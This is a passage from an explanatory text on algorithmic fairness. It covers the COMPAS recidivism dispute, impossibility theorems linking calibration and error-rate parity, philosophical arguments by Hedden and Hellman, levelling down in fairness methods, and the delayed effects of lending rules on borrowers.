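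## Why the fairness measures cannot all be met

Clearer rules could settle some of the conflicts over what chatbots and image generators produce. The conflicts between fairness measures for decisions about people are harder to resolve because they are mathematical. If two groups default on loans or reoffend at different rates, a bank or court generally can't satisfy all the main measures at once.

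### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked public records to see who had a new arrest within two years, which it counted as reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person will reoffend. "Flagged" in the table means a score of 5 or more.

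| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on COMPAS's errors. The tool had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. It had failed to flag 48% of the white defendants who reoffended and 28% of the Black defendants who did.

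Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the score by arguing that it met predictive parity. Among the people COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a high score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, argues that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the groups' different base rates. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated.

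ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. ProPublica counted how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged by COMPAS, which was 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Northpointe used figures that ProPublica had published to count how many of the people COMPAS flagged did reoffend, which was 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%).

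The gap between Black and white defendants grew when ProPublica raised its cut-off, which some critics had thought too low. When it counted only scores of 8 or more as a prediction of reoffending, Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to be wrongly rated high risk. A more serious criticism came from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), which found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, raising the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake inflated the base rates and the predictive values but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

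### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that if a score satisfies predictive parity and the groups have different base rates, the groups' error rates have to differ.

Suppose a group has N people and a base rate of p. A positive decision is a flag in the COMPAS case and an approval in the lending example. PPV is the share of positive decisions that are correct, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

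1. The number of correct positive decisions is N × p × TPR.
2. For each correct positive decision, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If PPV is 75%, for example, there is one wrong decision for every three correct ones.
3. The false positive rate is the number of wrong positive decisions divided by the N × (1 − p) people who don't have the outcome.

Putting these together and cancelling N gives

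FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, only the term p/(1 − p) can differ between them, and the false positive rate is higher in the group with the higher base rate. For ProPublica's data, this term is 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. So even if COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for both groups, its false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones (72% against 52%).

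The lender in the earlier example has a PPV of 75% and a TPR of 80% in both groups. The formula gives

- group A: 0.6/0.4 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.8 = 0.40
- group B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.25/0.75 × 0.8 = 0.114

These are the false positive rates of 40% and 11% in the original table. The lender did nothing special to produce the gap and can't close it without giving up one of the other two equalities.

If the lender gives up predictive parity to bring group B's error rates into line with group A's, it must approve 80% of the 30 people in group B who would repay, which is 24, and 40% of the 70 who would not, which is 28. Only 46% of the 52 people it approves in group B then repay, compared with 75% in group A. The lender makes 20 more loans to group B than it does now, but the number repaid stays at 24. With no new information about its applicants, it could reach these numbers by randomly refusing one in 12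 of the people it now approves in group B and approving one in three of those it now refuses.

The lender could instead keep predictive parity and lower group A's false positive rate to 11%. By the same formula, it would then approve only 23% of the people in group A who would repay, compared with 80% in group B.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, before anyone chooses a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

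- **Calibration within groups:** the stricter version of calibration, in which each score equals the actual share of people with the outcome.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can satisfy all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

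A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who don't, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Therefore

p = p·x + (1 − p)·y, which means that p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is when x is 1, because the right-hand side would then divide by zero. In that case y must be 0, and the method predicts perfectly.

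The lender's calibrated scores illustrate the theorem. Approved applicants score 75% in both groups, while refused applicants score 33% in group A and 9% in group B. Applicants who would not repay have an average score of 50% in group A and 16% in group B, while those who would repay average 67% in group A and 62% in group B.

Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict perfectly who will repay a loan or commit a crime. Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy the three conditions but don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the same score would then satisfy all three, but it wouldn't help a lender tell who is more likely to repay.

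The theorem also holds for people, such as a judge who estimates risk from experience, without software. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) extends the problem to decisions about how a public body divides resources between groups. It proves that fairness measures based on how much each group benefits can also be incompatible when they scale the benefits differently.

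### Demographic parity and calibration

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration for a simpler reason. Even perfect prediction wouldn't resolve this conflict, because a perfect forecaster would still approve twice as many people in group A as in group B.

With imperfect scores, the lender might get equal selection rates at one cut-off by luck, but not at every cut-off. If the same share of each group scored above every cut-off, the groups would have the same average score. Calibrated scores, however, must average 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

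The lender can still equalize selection rates by using a different cut-off for each group. To approve 64 people in group B, as it does in A, it would have to add 32 people with a score of 9%, of whom about three would repay. It would still refuse 36 people in group A with a score of 33%. The scores would remain calibrated, but the lender would be approving people less likely to repay than some it refused. If it instead raised group B's scores to get more people over a common cut-off, those scores would no longer be calibrated.

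Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the difference between their selection rates is

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR).

If a lender has the same true positive rate and false positive rate for two groups whose repayment rates differ, it can approve both groups at the same rate only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The lender would then approve people who default as readily as people who repay, so its decisions would be no better than random.

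### How large the conflict is in practice

These theorems require exact equality, which few people would insist on. A regulator who found false positive rates of 21% and 23% would probably not call the system unfair. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but this leaves open how close to equal or perfect they must be.

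In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) tested whether false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values could all be close to equal across groups. They used five datasets on school exams, loans, diabetes and American households, and compared groups by traits such as sex, race and place of residence, which gave 32 combinations of a prediction and a trait. For each combination, they imagined an organisation with a limited number of places, 30% of which would go to the wrong people. They then had a computer search for a set of people whose selection would keep all these measures close to equal.

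They found a solution for at least some number of places in 29 of the 32 combinations. The table gives examples.

| Prediction | Base rates | Share of people the organisation could select |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in New York, by sex | 44% and 49% | Any |
| Mathematics exam in Ukraine, by rural or urban home | 40% and 28% | 5% to 90% |
| Travel time in New York, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
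| Diabetes in Bangladesh, by sex | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam in Ukraine, by rural or urban home | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4% and 11% | None |

How hard the measures are to reconcile depends on the base rates themselves as well as the gap between them. The gap between racial groups in New York is larger than the gap in the German exam, but the measures were easier to reconcile in New York because the base rates were closer to 50%. In a separate theoretical analysis, Bell and colleagues found many solutions when they allowed each measure to differ by up to five percentage points and the base rates differed by less than 20 points. More accurate predictions reduced the conflict. Comparing narrower groups, such as Black women and white men, tended to increase it because their base rates are usually further apart.

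This is encouraging, but Bell and colleagues chose people whose outcomes they already knew. They proved that a fair selection existed, not that a model could find it in advance, and they acknowledge that finding such a model is the next problem.

Their tolerance is also easier to meet when an organisation selects few people. Suppose the lender has money for only 12 loans, and approves eight people in group A, of whom six repay, and four in group B, of whom three repay. Its predictive value is still 75% in both groups, and it now approves 10% of future repayers in each. Its false positive rates are 5% in A (two of 40) and 1.4% in B (one of 70). The gap has shrunk from 29 percentage points to less than four, so the lender passes a five-point test. But a person who would not repay is still 3.5 times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B, as before. The conflict has therefore become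 small only if the difference between the rates matters more than their ratio.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested trained models on later data, which is closer to real use. They studied four programmes that could not help everyone:

- mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas, for 500 people at risk of returning to jail
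- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students in El Salvador who might drop out of school
- help for 1,000 American classroom projects at risk of missing their fundraising targets

Before any adjustment, the models identified a much larger share of the people in need in some groups than in others. In Kansas, the true positive rate was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparities among students in El Salvador were even larger. The researchers then used earlier data to set a separate cut-off for each group that would equalise the true positive rates without changing the total number of places. When they applied these cut-offs to later data, the disparities fell sharply. The share of places that went to people who needed them changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes.

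Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because places were scarce. Near the top of a ranked list, the people just above and just below the cut-off are almost equally likely to need help, so swapping some of them loses little. The researchers expect larger losses where an organisation selects more people, or where its model predicts much worse for one group.

Their result concerns how much overall accuracy is lost by meeting one fairness measure. They did not also try to equalize false positive rates or predictive values, so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. Many supporters of equal treatment would reject separate cut-offs even if no accuracy were lost.

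The conflict remains large when base rates are far apart, predictions are weak and the decision affects many people. COMPAS has at least two of these features. It flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, and its predictions were right only about two-thirds of the time. Suppose its error rates had been the same in both groups, so that it flagged 63% of reoffenders and 32% of everyone else in each, matching its overall rates. Then 67% of the Black defendants it flagged would have reoffended, but only 56% of the white defendants it flagged. An 11-point gap in predictive value would have replaced the 21-point gap in false positive rates, giving a judge who knew about it a reason to consider the defendant's race.

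### Hedden's case for calibration

Since nobody can satisfy every measure, some philosophers have asked whether fairness requires all of them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that only calibration, of the eleven statistical measures he considers, might be necessary for fairness.

He asks the reader to imagine people who are each given a random weighted coin and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if that number is above 50%. In the simplest case, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

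| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 75%, 8 labelled 12.5% | 10 labelled 60%, 10 labelled 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, because it ignores the rooms and no other method could be expected to predict better. Yet it violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the rooms have the same base rate. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%, so they are harder to predict. Hedden argues that fairness can't require a measure that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate.

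Calibration is the only one of the eleven fairness measures that the algorithm cannot violate. Hedden also argues directly for calibration. If a score of 70% meant a 70% risk for men and a 50% risk for women, anyone who used the score would treat people differently because of their sex.

*People are not coins*, a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, replies that the coin example has little to do with most automated decisions today. The paper accepts that the other measures are not necessary for every system, but argues that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. The label on a coin gives the chance for that coin, whereas a credit score gives the repayment rate of people with similar records, and how well it describes a particular borrower depends on what the lender chose to record.

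Hedden anticipates part of this objection. He admits that race and sex, unlike the rooms, affect people's lives and have been the basis of oppression. He replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a measure isn't necessary for fairness. This is logically correct, but a measure can be useful without being necessary, just as a fire alarm that sometimes sounds when there is no fire can still be worth having. Hedden agrees that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness.

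Calibrated scores can also be obviously unfair. Suppose the lender studies each applicant in group A carefully but gives everyone in group B a score of 30%, the group's average. Group B's scores are calibrated, since 30% of the group would repay. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender refuses everyone in group B, including the 30 people who would have repaid. Comparing true positive rates would reveal the unfairness, because the lender approves 80% of future repayers in group A and none in group B. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and he suggests that a fair algorithm may also have to ignore group membership and proxies for it.

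But calibration and blindness can conflict too. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, and that every coin in one room has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in the other has a 30% chance. Scores can then be calibrated only if they take into account which room each coin is in, so he would give up blindness. Wisconsin made the same choice when it adopted separate risk tools for men and women.

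Hedden separates the fairness of a prediction from the justice of what people do with it. He compares an accurate algorithm to a charge for driving in a city at rush hour, which costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. A city could exempt them, but Hedden thinks it would be better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a state could leave a risk score alone and change its sentencing laws. This works if the same government controls both the score and the law. A company that sells a risk score can't change the law, and Hedden accepts that an organisation may then have good reason to modify an algorithm that is fair in itself. The researcher Ben Green goes further and proposes wider reform as a way around the theorem.

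### Hellman's case for comparing errors

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) begins with the same distinction between predictions and actions but reaches a different conclusion. Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how to treat that person, which also depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

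In one of her examples, a baby has been in a house with a bat. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but recommends treatment anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. In another example, a juror is 75% sure that a man punched someone. Given the same evidence, the juror should acquit him in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one, but should find him liable in a civil trial, where the two mistakes are about equally bad.

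Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. A court that required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but only probable guilt to convict Black ones, would produce different ratios for the two groups. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants. Wrongly flagging a Black defendant seems to have counted as a less serious mistake in COMPAS than wrongly flagging a white one.

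Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. Any single cut-off will produce more false positives and fewer false negatives in a group with more high-risk people. In Hedden's example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm treats both rooms alike. Equal ratios can also hide a serious problem. A medical test has the same ratio for both sexes if its false positive and false negative rates are both 10% for men and both 40% for women.

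For these reasons, Hellman treats unequal ratios as a warning that something may be wrong. The data may be wrong, for instance because police arrest one group more readily. The score may also add to an earlier injustice, which she calls **compounding injustice**. Suppose Black children attended worse schools, left earlier as a result, and are now more likely to reoffend because they left early. A score that counts their education against them may be accurate, but it uses that earlier injustice as a reason to treat them more harshly. A calibration check can't detect this, because the prediction is correct.

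The errors also have consequences even when the score is calibrated. Chouldechova considers a court that gives high-risk defendants longer sentences. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high score added ten months, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who also did not. If a high score instead brings help, as in the Kansas outreach programme, wrongly passing someone over may do them far more harm than wrongly selecting them.

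The legal scholar Aziz Huq objects that comparing defendants leaves out everyone else the decision affects. Much violent crime takes place within racial groups, so when a court wrongly releases a Black defendant, any victims are often Black too. Huq would ask whether the system does more good than harm to Black people as a whole. Hellman answers that fairness depends on how the system treats the Black people it scores compared with the white people it scores. Her answer fits the complaint of someone wrongly kept in jail, who gains little from hearing that other people of the same race are safer. Huq's question is more useful to a legislator deciding whether courts should use risk scores at all.

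Hellman and Hedden disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept unequal error rates as possible evidence that an algorithm is unfair, but not as proof. They differ mainly over calibration. Hedden considers it a plausible requirement of fairness, while Hellman thinks it mostly helps a judge or doctor know how far to trust a score. A judge needs this information to weigh the two kinds of mistake, so an organisation that follows Hellman still has a reason to keep its scores calibrated.

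Hellman's preferred remedy is to make predictions more accurate, which leaves fewer errors to fall unequally on the groups. She suggests letting a model use race to decide which other facts are informative. Unstable housing, for example, might help to predict reoffending among white people but not among Black people, and a model that can't use race has to treat it as equally informative for both. Hellman argues that American law allows more of this than developers assume. But she wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions, and a court or agency that followed her advice now would take a greater legal risk.

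## Whether some people may be made worse off for the sake of equality

The lender that approves 64 people in group A and 32 in group B can pass the four-fifths rule by approving only 40 people in group A, without giving group B any more loans. If it chooses the 24 people to drop at random, about 18 of them would have repaid, and its profit falls from 48 units to 36. The share of people in group A who would repay and are approved falls from 80% to 50% of all those who would repay, while the share in group B stays at 80%.

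This is called **levelling down**, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Hardly anyone would defend it in this case. It is harder to say whether fairness can ever justify making some people worse off, and what would have to be gained in return.

### How fairness methods level down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods level down by default, meaning that they achieve equality by making better-off groups worse off. Their main example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Suppose it finds 70% of these cases in Black patients and 90% in white patients. The developers can have it flag more Black patients when it is unsure, which might raise their figure to 80% but would also lead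 to some unnecessary scans. If the developers decide that any more false alarms would be unacceptable, they can still equalize the rates by flagging fewer white patients, until the software finds only 80% of their cancers too. This second change leaves ten more of every 100 white patients with cancer undiagnosed and helps no Black patients.

Engineers can make some people worse off for the sake of equality without meaning to. A rule such as equal true positive rates doesn't set a level for those rates, so 90% in both groups satisfies it, and so does 0%. Engineers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the rule. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model's prediction was uncertain, and both groups contain such cases. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Raising only the lower rate would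 mean changing decisions based on more certain predictions, which would reduce accuracy more.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They used Fairlearn to equalise selection rates, then true positive rates, then true negative rates. Each time, the toolkit improved the rate for the worse-off group and reduced it for the better-off group. IBM's toolkit did the same to women and men in a set of German credit records.

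In these tests, one group's loss came with a gain for the other. But Mittelstadt and colleagues then raised women's selection rate by as much as the standard method had without lowering men's, so the men's loss had been avoidable. They also cite a study of image software by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by lowering every group's average true positive rate. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports that, on all three datasets it examines, penalising a model for unequal performance led to models that engineers could have improved for one group without harming another.

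Regulators can also write rules that permit levelling down. In 2022 Meta settled allegations by the US Justice Department that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated. It agreed to make the people who see each housing advertisement more similar to the eligible audience in sex and estimated race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that the settlement's measure is based on the number of times an advertisement is shown rather than the number of people who see it. If women are half the eligible audience but get 60% of the views, Meta can reduce the gap by showing the advertisement to more men or repeatedly to the same men, or it can level down by showing it to fewer women.

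One study compared pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction narrowed the demographic gap, but the corrected advertisements reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's version. The loss of reach therefore came from the way Meta built its correction and was not necessary for equality.

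### Equality, priority and the worst off

Philosophers discussed levelling down long before computer scientists did. Derek Parfit distinguished valuing equality from giving priority to the worse off. A strict egalitarian thinks it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. This implies that if a city has too little public housing for everyone, abolishing it would be an improvement in at least one way. A prioritarian thinks a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever other people have. Levelling down benefits nobody, so a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

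Most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can say that levelling down improves equality but makes matters worse overall. In practice, they then differ little from prioritarians, but software that optimises a single measure of equality follows the strict version of egalitarianism, which values equality alone.

Suppose a hospital can choose between three systems for detecting a disease, and the two groups have equal numbers of patients with it.

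| | Cases found in group A | Cases found in group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 94% | 70% | 82% | 24 points |
| System 2 | 84% | 78% | 81% | 6 points |
| System 3 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0 points |

A hospital that wants to find the most cases chooses System 1. A hospital that cares only about equality chooses System 3, even though both groups do better under System 2. A prioritarian rejects System 3. Moving from System 1 to System 2 gains group B eight points and loses group A ten, so a prioritarian prefers System 2 to System 1 if finding a case in group B counts for more than 1.25 times as much as finding one in group A.

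**Minimax fairness** gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. Let h be a model, R the cost of its errors and a a group. The developer looks for

min over h of max over a of E[R(h(X), Y) ∣ A = a].

For each model, the developer finds the group with the worst average result, then chooses the model whose worst result is best. Here that is System 2, at 78%.

The choice between equality and minimax can greatly affect the better-off group. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated a lender using American credit scores from 300 to 850. They measured unfairness either as the difference between Black and white applicants' refusal rates or as the higher of the two rates. Both measures led the lender to lower its cut-off for Black applicants. Putting more weight on reducing the difference also led it to raise the cut-off for white applicants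 from about 600 to 700, while aiming to reduce the higher rate barely changed that cut-off.

A flaw of minimax is that it ignores how much the other groups lose. Under minimax, a system that finds 71% of cases in both groups is better than System 1, although group B gains one point and group A loses 23. A prioritarian could reject that trade. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead. If the hospital required 75%, Systems 2 and 3 would both pass, and it could choose the more accurate one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a separate floor for each group, which also makes levelling down impossible, though someone still has to decide where to set the floors.

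These rules are easiest to follow when one person can gain without another losing, as in diagnosis. But if a college has 100 places, each extra place for one group means one fewer for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses that are necessary to help someone else. They mention American college sport, where prestigious men's teams have received much more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to spend that much on every team, so some of the money for women's teams has to come from the men's teams.

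### Whose interests the measures serve

The economist Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker.

He imagines a company that promotes the employees it expects to be most profitable. Its software passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, which would make them less available outside normal hours. An economist then testifies that the software is unbiased because it maximises profit, as the company intended.

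According to Kasy, most fairness measures share this economist's reasoning. Equalized odds and predictive parity let a lender treat groups differently to the extent that they differ in repayment, which is what the lender cares about. A lender that could foresee every default would maximize its profit and make no mistakes in either group, so it would satisfy both measures. Kasy proves that a lender close to this ideal also comes close to satisfying both measures. He makes an exception for demographic parity, which ignores repayment.

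Kasy would judge a system by how its decisions change people's lives. One version of this goal is to maximise

E[v(Y)],

where Y is a person's welfare and v is a function that rises more slowly as welfare increases. If v is the square root, raising a person from 100 to 121 counts as much as raising someone else from 400 to 441. This is the prioritarian view in mathematical form.

Kasy's proof applies only to a decision-maker that predicts almost perfectly. The lender in the example already earns as much as it can with the scores it has, yet its false positive rates are 40% and 11%. Making them equal would cost it money, so equalized odds is a different goal from maximizing profit. Comparing error rates can also expose profitable unfairness, as when a lender saves money by studying only group A's applicants carefully. But Kasy is right that these measures don't show whether a loan would help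 a family without savings more than a rich one. To use his alternative, someone has to decide whose welfare counts, how to measure it and how much extra weight the worse off deserve.

### When equality matters although nobody gains

Egalitarians can reply that looking only at welfare misses a kind of wrong. Suppose a block of flats has a camera that opens the door for white tenants but often fails to recognise Black tenants, who have to call a guard. If the landlord switches the camera off and everyone calls the guard, nobody gets in faster, but Black tenants are no longer treated as if they didn't belong there.

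American courts have accepted a similar argument. *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984) concerned social security benefits that women could get more easily than men. The Supreme Court reasoned that unequal treatment can stigmatise people, apart from any money they lose, and that a court can remedy this injury by taking the benefit away from the favoured group.

Levelling down can also be an insult. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. This left Black and white residents equally without pools, but it also made clear that the city would rather have none than let Black residents share them. The Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. By contrast, Benton County, Oregon, acted in support of same-sex couples when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the dispute over same-sex marriage was resolved, and many gay and lesbian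 people understood it that way.

Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss these cases and see a possible parallel in AI, where a developer could temporarily make a system worse for the better-off group so that customers have to wait for a version that works for everyone. The egalitarian argument is stronger still for withdrawing a faulty system openly, as the landlord does. It is weak for the cancer software, because white patients don't know that anyone has reduced their chance of a diagnosis. A missed tumour also harms them far more than a wait at the door would, and Black patients still don't get the better screening they need.

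### Side effects of debiasing

Mitigation can also harm people whom its designers weren't thinking about. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce one type of stereotype at a time in ten language models and measured what happened to the others. They used four techniques:

- removing the direction that represents a trait from the model's activations at one layer
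- removing it at five layers
- editing some of the model's weights
- telling the model to avoid stereotypes

They aimed each technique at gender, race, religion or profession, which made 160 experiments, and tested all four types of stereotype every time.

The test gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something irrelevant. Let L be the percentage of items on which the model prefers a relevant continuation to the irrelevant one, and S the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The overall score is

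L × min(S, 100 − S)/50.

A perfect model has an L of 100 and an S of 50, and scores 100.

The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments, while the other scores got significantly worse in 31.5% of the evaluations. Attempts to reduce racial stereotypes lowered the score for race by 1.7 points on average and the score for profession by 3.2.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping. If L is 90 and S is 60, the score is 72. A technique that removes the preference for stereotypes but makes the model less coherent, reducing L to 70, lowers the score to 70. Chand and colleagues did find many cases in which one stereotype weakened and another grew stronger, but the religion test has only 78 items, so a few answers can change its result. The models were also small, with at most about seven billion parameters. Karvonen and Marks had much better results when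 they neutralised race and sex in models that screened job applicants. An employer should still test for biases it didn't set out to reduce.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, looked for methods that help one group without hurting another. They used seven collections of images, with tasks such as recognising malignant skin conditions in people with light and dark skin. A fairness method h passed their test if

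E[R(h(X), Y) ∣ A = a] ≤ E[R(h₀(X), Y) ∣ A = a] for every group a,

where h₀ is an ordinary model trained without any fairness rule. The method may therefore not increase any group's average cost of errors.

Tan and colleagues trained the ordinary model with unusual care, trying many settings and choosing the version that came closest to the best result for each group. Most specialised fairness methods did not reliably beat it when judged on accuracy as well as fairness. Some published methods may therefore look good only because researchers compared them with a badly trained model. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, often improved both fairness and accuracy. Large models that handle both images and text were more accurate on average but still had gaps between groups, and increasing their size helped little.

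This is encouraging for image recognition, where a better model can help everyone. But Tan and colleagues compare group averages, which can hide losses within a group. Suppose the lender uses the lottery described earlier to give group B the same error rates as group A. Two or three people in group B with a 75% chance of repaying lose their loans, while about 23 with a 9% chance get one. Group B has 20 more loans, but some of its most reliable borrowers are worse off.

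*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves that reordering a group in this way is wasteful if people with higher scores are more profitable and also benefit more from a loan. For any given number of loans to a group, lending to its highest scorers is then best for both the lender and the group's average score. Setting a separate cut-off for each group keeps its members in order of score. The choice of method for achieving demographic parity may also matter less than it seems. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Lohaus in which several such methods made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals.

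### Loans that hurt the borrower

So far, the lending example has mostly treated an approval as a benefit. Liu and colleagues ask what happens to borrowers afterwards. Let ρ(x) be the chance that someone with credit score x repays. A loan changes that person's score on average by

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the loss from defaulting, a negative number. Adding up these changes for everyone who gets a loan, and dividing by the size of the group, gives the change in the group's average score. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged.

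In one simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a borrower gains 75 points for repaying a loan and loses 150 for defaulting. With these figures, a loan helps a borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The table applies these figures to group B.

| Lender's policy | Approved | Repay | Default | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 32 | 24 | 8 | +6 |
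| Rent records identify the six missed borrowers | 38 | 30 | 8 | +10.5 |
| Four-fifths rule, best case | 52 | 30 | 22 | −10.5 |
| Four-fifths rule, new borrowers picked at random | 52 | about 26 | about 26 | about −20 |

Meeting the four-fifths rule with extra loans would worsen group B's credit and make it harder for its members to borrow next time. Better information about who can repay raises the group's average without making any member worse off.

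Liu and colleagues show that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can each raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that neither rule is always better than the other. The risk of lowering the score is greatest when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population. A lender that has to equalise the rates loses less by changing its policy for the small group than for the large one, so it may lend to many people in the small group who can't repay. Equal true positive rates can also hurt the disadvantaged group by leading a lender to give it fewer loans than it would if it were free to maximise profit.

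A fairness rule that makes a lender lend more to a group is less likely to harm its members, and more likely to help them, if the lender underestimates how likely they are to repay. Such a lender refuses people who would repay. The same rule can cause harm at a bank that doesn't make this mistake.

Liu and colleagues suggest the more direct approach of raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds a similar idea into training by looking for the most accurate model that keeps later harm within set limits. Both require a good forecast of how a loan will affect people's lives. A credit score is an incomplete measure of that, since a loan that ends in default may still have paid for an urgent operation.

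An ordinary lender can also be too cautious for its borrowers' good. Valdrighi and colleagues consider a lender that loses five times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan, so it refuses anyone with less than an 83% chance of repaying. An applicant with a 75% chance would gain about 19 points on average from a loan, but the lender expects to lose money on her. If she repays, however, she becomes a safer customer.

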